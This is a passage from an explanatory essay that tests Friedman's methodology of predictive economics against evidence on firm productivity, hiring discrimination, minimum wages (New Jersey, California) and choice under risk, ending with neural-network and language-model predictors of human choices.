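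In another 2004 study, Syverson found good evidence that competition does remove the worst performers. Ready-mixed concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so plants compete only with others nearby. Where construction was denser, builders could switch between plants more easily. Productivity in those areas was higher on average and varied less between plants, mainly because fewer plants were very unproductive. Competition worked as Friedman said, but its strength depended on how easily customers could go elsewhere.

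Productivity gaps alone can't show that the less productive plants fail to maximise profit. A plant with old machines may be making the best possible use of them, and new machines may cost more than they would bring in. To rule this out, researchers would have to find a profitable improvement that firms could have made but hadn't.

### Free advice for Indian weavers

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues looked for such an improvement in an experiment on 17 large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, published as *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each of the 20 plants in the experiment. They then spent four more months at 14 of the plants, chosen at random, helping managers adopt better practices from a list of 38. The other six plants got no further help. Most of the practices were simple, such as recording why looms broke down, checking the cloth daily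 for defects and keeping track of the yarn in the storeroom.

In the first year, productivity rose 17 per cent at the plants that received the full help, compared with the others. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this added about $300,000 to each plant's annual profit, enough to make the advice worthwhile even at commercial rates. Within three years, the firms that had received it were opening more plants.

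Some owners had never heard of these practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable, so they had not rejected them after weighing the costs correctly. Friedman's hypothesis is that firms behave as if they had *full* knowledge of what they need to maximise their returns. These firms did not behave that way, though they may have been maximising profit given what they knew.

The sample was small and covered one industry in one region, so it can't show how common such missed opportunities are. But the researchers could explain why competition had not closed the badly run plants. Import duties protected them from foreign cloth, and new rivals needed a lot of capital. Well-run firms were also slow to expand and take business from them, because owners trusted only close relatives to manage a plant. The number of men in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than the quality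 of its management did.

Bloom and three colleagues returned about nine years after the experiment began and reported their findings in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants that had received the full help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy, but they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another. So profitable habits only partly persisted, and there was little sign of the imitation that Alchian had counted on.

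### Can a competitive employer afford prejudice?

Friedman's hypothesis that employers' prejudices do not affect hiring in a competitive industry is a direct test of the selection argument. He expected discrimination to be associated with monopoly. He thought competitive employers would discriminate significantly only if their other employees were unwilling to work with people of a particular race or religion, or if customers objected to dealing with those people.

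The reasoning is that prejudice costs money. An employer who turns away good black applicants has to pay more for equally good white ones, or hire less able ones. A monopolist can cover the extra cost out of its profits. In a competitive industry, a rival who hires the rejected applicants will have lower costs and can undercut the prejudiced employer.

Sandra Black and Philip Strahan tested the part about monopoly in *The Division of Spoils* (2001), although they studied the treatment of women, not race or religion. For decades, American states had restricted where banks could open branches and whether banks from other states could enter. Most states removed these restrictions between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, but in different years, so Black and Strahan could compare bank employees' pay in states that had deregulated with pay in states that had not yet. Men's wages in banking fell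 by about 12 per cent after deregulation, while women's fell by 3 per cent. Women's share of managerial jobs also rose.

Protected banks had apparently been sharing their extra profits with employees, mostly with the men. Friedman's reasoning, which he published decades before most of the states deregulated banking, implies this. The results show that competition reduced the difference in how banks treated men and women, but Black and Strahan did not measure prejudice, and employers' attitudes may still have mattered.

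A much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), tested whether discrimination has disappeared from big companies. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest employers, randomly giving the applicants distinctively black or white names. Employers called or messaged about a quarter of the applicants with white names. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

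Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost, and companies that discriminated in one place or at one time tended to do so in others. About half of the variation in the racial gap was between industries, which could reflect the prejudices of customers or other employees, as Friedman allowed. The other half was between companies in the same industry. This half is harder to attribute to customers, since rivals often serve similar people, but it could still reflect differences in their workforces.

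This is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it. Kline, Rose and Walters did not ask who at each company was prejudiced, and many of the largest employers have some power over their prices. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore say that these industries are not competitive enough. Friedman acknowledged in a footnote that a rigorous version of the hypothesis would have to specify how to measure both discrimination and monopoly. Unless economists settle how to measure monopoly before they see the results, they can explain away any company that discriminates by calling its industry a partial monopoly.

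Companies that discriminated more also tended to be less profitable. Discrimination may have reduced their profits, or bad management may have caused both problems. If discrimination is the cause, these companies should gradually lose business to their rivals. But if it lowers their growth by only a fraction of a percentage point a year, their market share will fall even more slowly than the worse bakery's did, and black applicants will keep losing job offers in the meantime.

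## What minimum wages do to employment

Near the start of his essay, Friedman used the minimum wage as an example of a political dispute that better predictions could settle. It ought to be easier to settle than the dispute about prejudice, because the law states the wage and government statisticians count the jobs. He thought nearly everyone wanted workers to earn a living wage and that people disagreed about the law because they expected different results. Supporters predicted that it would raise low pay without putting many people out of work. Opponents predicted that the harm to people who lost their jobs would outweigh the gains of those who kept them. Friedman expected agreement about the consequences to remove much of the disagreement about the law, though not all of it. He added that this was a factual claim that evidence could refute.

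### One café, two predictions

Suppose a café is deciding how many people to employ. The last column of the table shows how much each additional worker adds to its hourly takings, after the cost of ingredients. The second column shows the wage it would have to offer to attract that many workers if it were the only employer in a remote village. Everyone gets the same wage, so to attract a fourth worker the café also has to raise the pay of the first three.

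| Workers | Hourly wage needed to attract them | Total wage bill | Added to the wage bill by the last worker | Added to takings by the last worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £7 | £7 | £7 | £20 |
| 2 | £8 | £16 | £9 | £18 |
| 3 | £9 | £27 | £11 | £16 |
| 4 | £10 | £40 | £13 | £14 |
| 5 | £11 | £55 | £15 | £12 |
| 6 | £12 | £72 | £17 | £10 |

In the first case, the café is in a city, where hundreds of others compete for the same workers and the going wage is £11. It can hire as many people as it likes at that wage, so the village wages in the table don't apply. It hires five, because the fifth adds £12 to takings and costs £11, while a sixth would add only £10. If the government then sets a minimum wage of £13, the fifth worker costs more than he or she brings in, so the café keeps four. Other cafés make the same calculation, and employment falls. The cafés also serve less coffee, which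 raises its price and saves some of the jobs, but not all.

In the village, the café hires four people at £10. A fifth would bring in £12 but add £15 to the wage bill, because the café would have to pay the new worker £11 and each of the other four another £1. Economists call an employer in this position a monopsonist. If the government sets a minimum wage of £11, the café has to pay everyone £11 whether or not it hires a fifth worker, so hiring one adds only £11 to the wage bill. The café hires that person, and employment goes up. A minimum of £13 would take it back to four workers, and one of £15 would leave it with three.

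An employer has some of this power if some of its staff would stay after a small pay cut, perhaps because the nearest other job is a long bus ride away. It doesn't have to be the only employer in a village.

### Lester's comparison and Stigler's reply

Richard Lester undertook his questionnaire because he was puzzled that employment in some Southern industries had grown faster than in the North despite the minimum wage, which Mongin dates to around 1940. This growth was evidence against the competitive prediction, but Southern industry may have been expanding for other reasons and might have expanded even faster without the law.

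Friedman's footnote on the quarrel also mentions Lester's evidence from the Papen plan, a German scheme of 1932 that let firms cut wages if they took on more staff. Friedman complained that Lester's other arguments almost hid the evidence that mattered. George Stigler was the only other participant who discussed this evidence.

In the same year, Stigler (1946) argued against a higher national minimum in *The Economics of Minimum Wage Legislation*. Burkhauser and Finegan, in *The Economics of Minimum Wage Legislation Revisited*, quote the two questions he thought important: whether such laws reduce poverty and whether there are efficient alternatives. He relied mainly on the competitive prediction of lost jobs, but accepted that a well-chosen minimum could raise employment where employers control wages. He did not think a single national minimum could achieve this, because the right level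 would differ between firms and change over time. The café shows why this is a reasonable worry, since a minimum of £11 creates a job in the village and £15 destroys one.

### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

In the 1970s economists mostly tested the competitive prediction with national figures for teenage employment. They usually found that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1 to 3 per cent. But a national law leaves no unaffected part of the country for comparison, so other changes at the same time could distort the result.

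New Jersey provided a better test in April 1992, when it raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 Burger King, KFC, Wendy's and Roy Rogers restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again about eight months later. Thirty-nine restaurants didn't respond to the second round of calls, so Card and Krueger sent someone to each one to see whether it had closed.

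With each part-timer counted as half a worker, average employment per restaurant rose from 20.4 to 21.0 workers in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. If employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, the higher minimum wage added an average of 2.76 workers per restaurant, or 13 per cent.

Most of that gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether employment in New Jersey would have fallen similarly without the law. Card and Krueger had a good check on this. Some New Jersey restaurants already paid $5 or more, so the law hardly affected them. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as restaurants in Pennsylvania.

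The prices fitted the monopsony model less well. A monopsonist that hires more people also produces more, so prices should have fallen. Instead, pre-tax meal prices rose about 4 per cent more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, roughly as the competitive model predicts. Card and Krueger also looked at restaurants that paid staff a bonus for finding recruits, which might be a sign that they were short of workers at the wage they offered. These restaurants had not grown faster than the others. Card and Krueger acknowledged that neither model could explain both the jobs and the prices.

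Neumark and Wascher (2000), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, made the same comparison with payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. They found that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6 per cent relative to Pennsylvania. They also found that changes in staffing varied three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payroll records, which suggested that managers had given inaccurate answers.

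The records' weak point was their source, since the Employment Policies Institute, a think tank critical of minimum wages, had started collecting them. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) traced the disagreement to restaurants belonging to one franchisee, who had supplied all the original Pennsylvania data. They also obtained official payroll-tax records for the main chains, which showed employment growing at a similar rate in both states or slightly faster in New Jersey. Staffing varied about as much in these records as in Card and Krueger's telephone survey.

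A federal increase in 1996 reversed the comparison, because it affected Pennsylvania but not New Jersey, where the state minimum was already higher. Pennsylvania did not lose jobs relative to New Jersey. In their 2000 reply, Card and Krueger concluded that the 1992 rise had "little or no systematic effect" on fast-food employment. This is more believable than a gain of 13 per cent, but it is still a problem for anyone who expected substantial losses.

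### 138 increases at once

Even a careful comparison of two states can mislead if something unusual happens in one of them. Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer (2019) therefore studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. In one version of their analysis, they compared each state that raised its minimum with other states, about 28 on average, that had not changed theirs for several years before or after. The number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell by about 1.7 per cent of total employment, but the number paying up to $5 above it rose by almost the same amount. Employers had apparently raised the pay for the low-wage jobs rather than cutting them.

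Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reworked this version in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* and found job losses. One of their objections is that Cengiz and colleagues measured jobs per resident. Suppose a state with a million residents and 600,000 jobs loses 1 per cent of each. It still has 0.6 jobs per resident, but 6,000 fewer jobs. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population constant and counted jobs at every wage, including those far above the minimum, total employment fell by 0.6 per cent if large states counted for more and by 1.3 per cent if every state counted equally.

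The objection is good if the minimum wage made people leave. If they left for some other reason, the state would have lost jobs anyway, and dividing by population is a sensible correction. Nearly two thirds of the 1.3 per cent loss is also in jobs paying at least $5 above the new minimum, which is suspicious because the law should affect those jobs least. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez point out that minimum wages can force firms to close, in which case well-paid employees would lose their jobs too, but those states may just have been doing badly.

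Their results for restaurants are harder to dismiss, because restaurants employ many people at or near the minimum. All the main estimates show job losses of 0.9 to 2.0 per cent, even when they measure jobs per resident. The near-zero effect across the whole economy could therefore be compatible with small losses in restaurants, the industry economists have studied most.

### Twenty dollars in California

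In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 for fast-food chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, calculates that $20 was about 77 per cent of the state's median hourly wage. A minimum wage that high should eliminate many jobs if any minimum wage does.

KQED reported early findings by Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy that the law had not harmed employment. They used provisional official figures, which showed about 750,000 jobs in restaurants of this type in both July 2023 and July 2024. Pepperdine University (2025) noted that the state later reduced its estimate for December 2024 by 21,500 jobs, or 2.5 per cent.

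Jeffrey Clemens and three colleagues used payroll-tax records instead. The Cato Institute published their summary of the first version, from July 2025, which shows how much depends on the comparison:

- Compared with fast food in the rest of the country, California lost 2.7 per cent of its fast-food jobs in a year.
- Californian fast food had previously been growing slightly faster than elsewhere, and allowing for this made the loss 3.2 per cent.
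- Allowing instead for how other Californian industries were doing made it 3.6 per cent.

The revised version of *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) puts the job loss after one year at 3 per cent in one official data set and 1.5 per cent in another. After two years it was about 3.5 per cent in both. The main difficulty is that only California passed this law, so any other trouble specific to its restaurants would look like an effect of the wage. But many other states were raising their own minimum wages, which could make California's loss look too small.

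Dube analysed the same two sources and was much less pessimistic. He estimated that fast-food pay rose by about 7 per cent. In an ordinary comparison with other places, employment fell by 0.19 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in pay, which implies a loss of about 1.3 per cent. When he gave more weight to places whose earlier record resembled California's, the loss shrank to about 0.3 per cent. Across 32 versions of the calculation, the results ranged from a loss of about 2 per cent to a gain of nearly 2 per cent, so they don't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

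Other researchers have turned to private data. Fortune (2026) reported that a study by Reich found an 11 per cent rise in weekly pay and no loss of jobs. Reich used data from the payments company Square, the jobs site Glassdoor and mobile phones, which may not represent all restaurants equally well. Northeastern University (2026) reported that Hitanshu Pandit, who also used phone data, found that employers had cut hours. Pandit found no such effect at exempt restaurants in enclosed venues, which makes a wider change in the state a less likely cause. However, phone data can't confirm that people in the building were being paid. If he is right, studies that only count workers miss part of the effect, because the competitive model predicts that employers will buy less labour, and they may do so by shortening shifts.

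The disagreement is fairly narrow. Suppose that pay rose by 8 per cent, as Clemens and his colleagues report in their summary, and that 3.5 per cent of jobs disappeared. If hours stayed the same, fast-food workers as a group would earn about 4 per cent more. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether a rise for 96 or 97 workers in every 100 is worth the loss of three or four jobs. Friedman expected better predictions to remove most of the disagreement about policy, but as the predicted losses shrink, the argument depends more on how much weight people give to those who lose.

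### Can employers really set wages?

Economists who accepted the New Jersey results could keep profit maximisation and assume that employers have some power to set wages, instead of competing for workers at a going wage. Machlup had defended the theory of the firm in a similar way, by switching to a different model when one fitted badly. But a monopsony model can fit a gain in employment, a loss or no change, depending on how much power the economist assumes, so economists need evidence for it besides the employment figures it was meant to explain.

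Some good evidence of this kind comes from the South that Lester wrote about. In *Monopsony and Minimum Wages*, Seltzer studied tobacco-leaf processing in Virginia and North Carolina, where the first federal minimum forced up wages but employment still rose in a sample of firms. He also checked the monopsony model's assumptions directly and found that workers could not easily move to other jobs and that employers paid them less than they added to revenue. The study covers only one industry in one period, but these findings together support the model much more strongly than the rise in employment alone.

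In *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, first circulated in 2019, José Azar and colleagues looked for the same thing across modern America. They used job advertisements to measure how few employers were hiring shop workers in each area. Minimum wages reduced employment where many employers were competing for staff, but the losses shrank as the number of employers fell, and employment appeared to rise where there were fewest. An average effect near zero could therefore hide losses in some places and gains in others. The comparison is imperfect because areas with few employers tend to be rural and may differ in other ways.

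A monopsonist that pays low wages loses staff and has trouble replacing them, so a higher minimum wage should also reduce the rate at which workers leave. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, studied fast-food restaurants in counties where the minimum rose to $15 over seven years. They compared each county with a weighted mixture of other counties, chosen so that the mixture resembled it before the increases. They found no loss of jobs and fewer departures, and at McDonald's wages rose faster than prices. They concluded that employers had been making extra profit by keeping wages down, and that the higher minimum had removed some of it.

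Dube found an even sharper fall in departures in California, of between 1.7 and 4.2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in pay. Fewer departures may also explain part of the apparent job loss, because the payroll-tax records count everyone who worked during a particular pay period. If one cook replaces another within that period, both are counted. When fewer cooks leave, the count falls even if the kitchen has as many staff as before.

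However, fewer departures don't prove that employers have power over wages, because people in a competitive market would also keep a job that the law had made better paid than the alternatives. The simplest monopsony model also still gets prices wrong. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* that restaurant meal prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose 3.3 to 3.6 per cent relative to those in 17 areas elsewhere. Reich found that fast-food prices rose 1.5 per cent. The evidence suggests that employers have some power over wages, at least in some places, but doesn't show that this is the main reason job losses have been small.

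### Which comparison is the test?

Friedman's rule was to compare a theory's predictions with experience. But the prediction here is about how employment under the law differs from employment without it, and nobody can observe both in the same place at the same time. Researchers have to use somewhere else as a comparison, such as Pennsylvania, 28 other states, or a weighted mixture of counties. They then have to show that employment there would have changed in the same way as in the place that raised its minimum wage, had the law stayed the same. Card and Krueger did this by examining the New Jersey restaurants that already paid well, and they challenged Neumark and Wascher by finding out whose restaurants were in the sample. So even a test of predictions depends on assumptions, and researchers spent much of the dispute checking whether those were realistic.

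Friedman knew that such evidence was hard to interpret. He wrote that without controlled experiments, unsuccessful hypotheses in economics are "seldom downed for good". He thought this slowed agreement but did not count against his rule, and more than seventy years of argument about minimum wages are consistent with that.

The history also supports Friedman because complaints that real employers don't calculate like textbook ones did little to shake the competitive model of the labour market. The serious challenge came when Card and Krueger reported that the job losses it predicted had not happened. Yet Lester's evidence against the same prediction had made little difference in 1946. By the 1990s, clearer comparisons made a failed prediction harder to explain away, and more developed models of how employers set wages provided an alternative to the competitive model.

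To choose between the two models, economists then needed evidence about employers themselves, such as how many compete for the same workers and how much less they pay than those workers bring in. Friedman could treat this evidence as a test of further predictions, while Hausman could see it as a check on the models' assumptions. An economist who refused to consider it would have had no good way to decide whether a minimum wage rise that did no harm in New Jersey would also be safe in a city with hundreds of competing cafés.

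## How people choose between gambles

Friedman complained that economists can rarely run controlled experiments. Gambles are an exception, because an experimenter can set every prize and probability and then record what people choose. Friedman had defended a theory of such choices in 1948, on much the same grounds as he gave in his essay five years later. Psychologists have since proposed a more realistic theory, and computer scientists have built programs that predict choices without a stated theory. Gambles are therefore a good case for studying what happens when economists judge their work only by how well it predicts.

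### One curve for insurance and lotteries

Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of a gamble, an economist multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Expected utility theory is the hypothesis that people choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a shopkeeper has £10,000, most of it in stock, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a fire will destroy £6,400 of it. If the utility of any amount is its square root, the £10,000 has a utility of 100, and the £3,600 left after a fire would have a utility of 60. Without insurance, the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, the same as having £9,216 for certain. The shopkeeper should therefore pay up to £784 for full insurance, even though the average loss is only £640. If an insurer charges £700, both sides will be better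 off.

Insurance is attractive here because the utility curve is concave, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Nobody with such a curve would buy a lottery ticket, because lotteries pay out less than they take in and each pound won would add less utility than each pound spent on tickets. Yet many people who insure their homes also buy lottery tickets. Friedman and Leonard Savage noted that Alfred Marshall had avoided this contradiction by giving up utility maximisation as an explanation of risky choices.

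They kept it and changed the curve. Appelbaum and Katz's *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function* describes the new curve as concave, then convex, then concave again. In the convex part, each extra pound adds more utility than the last. Suppose our shopkeeper can pay £100 for a one in 1,000 chance of £50,000. The ticket returns only 50p in the pound on average, so it is worth buying only if the average pound of the prize adds more than twice as much utility as a pound of the price. With the square root curve, winning would bring the shopkeeper's utility to about 245. If the curve steepens above £10,000 so that winning brings utility to 700, buying the ticket gives an expected utility of 0.999 × 99.5 + 0.001 × 700, or 100.1. That is just above the 100 the shopkeeper has without the ticket, so the shopkeeper will buy both the ticket and the insurance.

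Friedman and Savage suggested that a small gain leaves people in their own social class while a large one lifts them into another, which could explain why the curve steepens. They did not think anyone consults such a curve, and they introduced the billiard player to defend this theory.

Friedman and Savage drew the curve to fit the fact that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, so that fact can't test it. By the standard of the 1953 essay, it has to predict something they did not already know. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz pointed out that the curve implies people whose wealth puts them in the middle of the convex part should be eager to toss a coin that will make them either rich or poor. But people of middling wealth generally avoid such bets. Markowitz proposed that the curve's bends depend on the wealth a person is used to, an idea that psychologists later developed.

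### Ticket number 34

The French economist Maurice Allais found a more serious problem, which changing the curve cannot solve. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of it in Israel and published the results in 1979. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then had about 3,000 a month to live on. The test is easiest to follow if we imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

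| Gamble | Tickets 1 to 33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Given a choice between A and B, 82 per cent of the 72 respondents chose B. Given a choice between C and D, 83 per cent chose C. Most people made both choices.

Let *u* be any utility function, with *u*(0) = 0. Setting it to zero there makes no difference, since adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change which option has the highest total. Someone who prefers B to A must have

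*u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.66 *u*(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 *u*(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500).

But someone who prefers C to D must have

0.33 *u*(2,500) > 0.34 *u*(2,400),

which is exactly the opposite. The curve can have as many bends as we like, and it still won't fit both choices.

This is because, in each pair in the table, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person picks, so according to the theory they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D.

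Savage made the same pair of choices as most people when Allais tried a similar problem on him in 1952. He later set out the tickets in a table like this one, decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. Changing his answer was reasonable if expected utility is advice about how to choose, but it doesn't help predict what people will choose before they have seen the table. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces the dispute to irreconcilable views about scientific knowledge, with Savage and Friedman on one side and Allais and Samuelson on the other.

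Friedman could still have said that the theory was meant to predict insurance and investment decisions, not answers to questionnaires about hypothetical gambles. Its small errors in laboratory experiments would then matter no more than air resistance that slows a falling ball by a tiny fraction of a second.

### What a refused coin toss implies

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (1997, final version 2000) that expected utility theory also has trouble explaining ordinary caution. He considered people who refuse a coin toss in which they would lose $100 or gain $110, as many sensible people would. Expected utility theory can explain their refusal only by assuming that their utility curve is concave.

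Suppose someone would refuse this bet however rich they were. The $110 they might gain must then be worth no more to them than the $100 they might lose, so the average dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar lost. Because the curve is concave, the last dollar gained is worth less than the average dollar gained, and the last dollar lost is worth more than the average dollar lost. These two dollars are $210 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh every time the person becomes $210 richer.

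Once they are $21,000 richer, the value of an extra dollar has fallen by one-eleventh 100 times, to less than a thirteen-thousandth of what it was. All the dollars they could ever gain are together worth no more than 210 × 11, or 2,310, of the dollars they have now. Rabin's more exact calculation shows that this person would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

| Refuses a coin toss to lose $100 or gain | Must also refuse to lose $1,000 or gain | The same, for someone with $290,000 who is known to refuse the small bet only below $300,000 |
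|---|---|---|
| $101 | $1,010 | $1,010 |
| $105 | $1,570 | $1,570 |
| $110 | Any sum | $718,190 |
| $125 | Any sum | $160 billion |

The results in the last column are still absurd, even though they require no assumption about how cautious the person would be with wealth above $300,000. This addresses the objection that nobody knows how a person would bet at every level of wealth.

Rabin accepted that expected utility may be a useful model of insurance against very large losses. His result shows that a single curve can't also explain why people are cautious about small ones. Dropping expected utility isn't enough to solve this problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) proved that similar arguments apply to a wide range of other theories.

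### Is psychology evidence?

One of Rabin's referees reminded him that many economists treat the utility curve only as a compact description of what people choose, with no psychological meaning. Rabin replied in a footnote that his mathematics did not depend on a psychological interpretation.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, turned the referee's view into a general defence of standard economics. They argued that economic models describe only choices, so discoveries about the brain cannot refute them. *The idea of neuroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides about this argument, illustrates it with two accounts of risk aversion. A brain scientist attributes much of it to immediate fear and traces the fear to the amygdala, a part of the brain. An economist calls people risk averse if their utility curve is concave, and this statement would still be true if the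 fear came from somewhere else.

Gul and Pesendorfer's position is narrower than their paper's title suggests. In a passage that Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they say that economists commonly take inspiration from psychology and consider experiments that challenge a model's behavioural assumptions. The results of Allais and Rabin are about choices, so they count as evidence even on this strict view. In 1991, Gul published a theory based on people's aversion to disappointment that can accommodate the Allais choices.

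Their argument is good as a matter of logic, but economists often need to know more than they can learn from choices. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists already use other evidence. Rabin gives the example of someone who would rather have $5 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if it snows. We can infer that they think rain is at least twice as likely as snow, but only if $10 is worth at least twice as much to them as $5. We can't learn both what they believe and how much they value money from the choice alone.

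Experimenters tried to get round this by paying people in chances of winning $100, since according to expected utility theory a 10 per cent chance is worth exactly twice as much as a 5 per cent chance. Rabin objected that the method is either unnecessary or unjustified. If the theory is right, people are almost indifferent to risk over stakes of $10, so the experimenters could simply pay cash. If people are cautious at these stakes, the theory is wrong, and economists have no reason to trust evidence collected by a method that assumes it.

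Behavioural economists want to replace such assumptions. Thaler (2016) calls the people in standard models "Econs", who have unlimited intelligence and willpower, and recommends studying humans instead. An economist who follows Friedman can still ask whether the change improves any predictions.

### Does better psychology predict better?

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility was prospect theory, which they published with the Israeli results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it to cover gambles with many outcomes. The theory differs from expected utility in three main ways:

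- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, usually what they have now, and not as levels of wealth.
- A loss matters more than a gain of the same size, by a factor of about 2.25 in the 1992 estimates.
- People do not weight outcomes by their probabilities. They give too much weight to small chances, and they treat the step from 99 per cent to certainty as much larger than the step from 33 to 34 per cent.

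The last of these explains the Allais choices. With the 1992 formula, a 33 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.334, a 34 per cent chance 0.339, a 99 per cent chance 0.912 and certainty 1. If the value of 2,400 is set at 1, the value of 2,500 is about 1.037. In both pairs, the higher prize on tickets 1 to 33 adds 0.334 × 0.037, or about 0.012. When D is the alternative, giving up the prize on ticket 34 subtracts only 0.339 − 0.334, or about 0.005, so people choose C. When B is the alternative, it subtracts 1 − 0.912, or 0.088, so they choose B, the certain prize.

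Overweighting small chances can also make people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, so the theory does not need a curve that bends at the border between social classes. The theory makes sense of Rabin's cautious people too, who refuse to risk $100 for $110 because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please them. Under the 1992 value function, they would risk $1,000 for a gain of about $2,500 if they gave both outcomes of the coin toss equal weight.

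Prospect theory was designed to fit many of these facts, just as Friedman and Savage had designed their curve to fit insurance and lotteries. Insurance that might not pay is a fairer test. Suppose a fire policy costs £100 and the insurer offers a cheaper version that does not pay one valid claim in 100. Under plausible assumptions about the utility curve, expected utility theory implies that customers will want only slightly more than £1 off. Peter Wakker, Thaler and Tversky found that people wanted more than £20 off. Prospect theory predicts this reluctance, because the cheaper policy replaces certainty with a 99 per cent chance. The evidence comes from questionnaires rather than sales, but it concerns the kind of purchase that Friedman and Savage wanted to explain.

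Other economists are much less impressed. In *Risky Curves*, Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder (2011) reviewed 60 years of research and concluded that nobody had found a utility function, or anything similar, that usefully predicted choices beyond the data used to estimate it. They also found no practical use of such functions in finance, insurance or gambling, where good predictions would be worth a lot of money.

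To decide who is right, we need to know how much better any theory could have done. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan published a way of measuring this in 2022. People vary, so even the best possible theory will make some errors if it knows only the prizes and the probabilities. Fudenberg and his colleagues therefore compared a theory with both a crude rule and the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

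completeness = (error of the crude rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the crude rule − smallest possible error).

Suppose the crude rule is that people value a lottery at its average payout, and its average error is 100. If the smallest possible error is 60 and the theory's error is 62, the theory removes 38 of the 40 points of avoidable error, so its completeness is 95 per cent. Prospect theory's reported score was also 95 per cent for predicting how much people thought simple lotteries were worth. Even a psychologist who found a theory with a perfect score could improve very little on those predictions.

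This contradicts Friedman and Sunder less than it seems to. The lotteries were simple and prospect theory's parameters came from answers to the same kind of question, so a high score does not show that the theory will predict what people do in an insurance office. The theory is also quite flexible. In later work, Fudenberg, Liang and Wayne Gao found that it could fit many patterns of choice they had invented, which makes its success with real choices less impressive.

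### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Joshua Peterson and four colleagues found more room for improvement in a larger experiment, published in *Science* in 2021, in which people chose between the two gambles in each of about 10,000 pairs. Most earlier experiments had used a few dozen pairs, often picked because a particular theory would predict people's choices wrongly.

The researchers trained neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict people's choices between gambles. They started with a network that followed the form of expected utility theory. It could learn a utility curve of any shape, but it had to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results. They then relaxed these rules, first by letting the network learn how to weight probabilities, as in prospect theory, and eventually by letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered.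 With enough data, the less constrained networks predicted better, so people do not seem to value each gamble separately and then compare them.

Peterson and his colleagues also found a simpler model that predicted almost as well as their most accurate network. Their machine-learned predictor helped them find this theory, which people could understand. The simpler model has two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it mixes them differently depending on the pair of gambles.

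### A language model trained on 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues studied much more than gambles. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Meta had trained to predict text. They trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and called the result Centaur. A typical transcript about gambles describes an 80 per cent chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points, then records which one the participant chose.

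Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and used Centaur to predict what these people had chosen. On average, it gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the option a person picked. Specialised psychological models, including one based on prospect theory, gave that option about 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. It also did better in an experiment with three slot machines, although none of the training experiments had exactly three.

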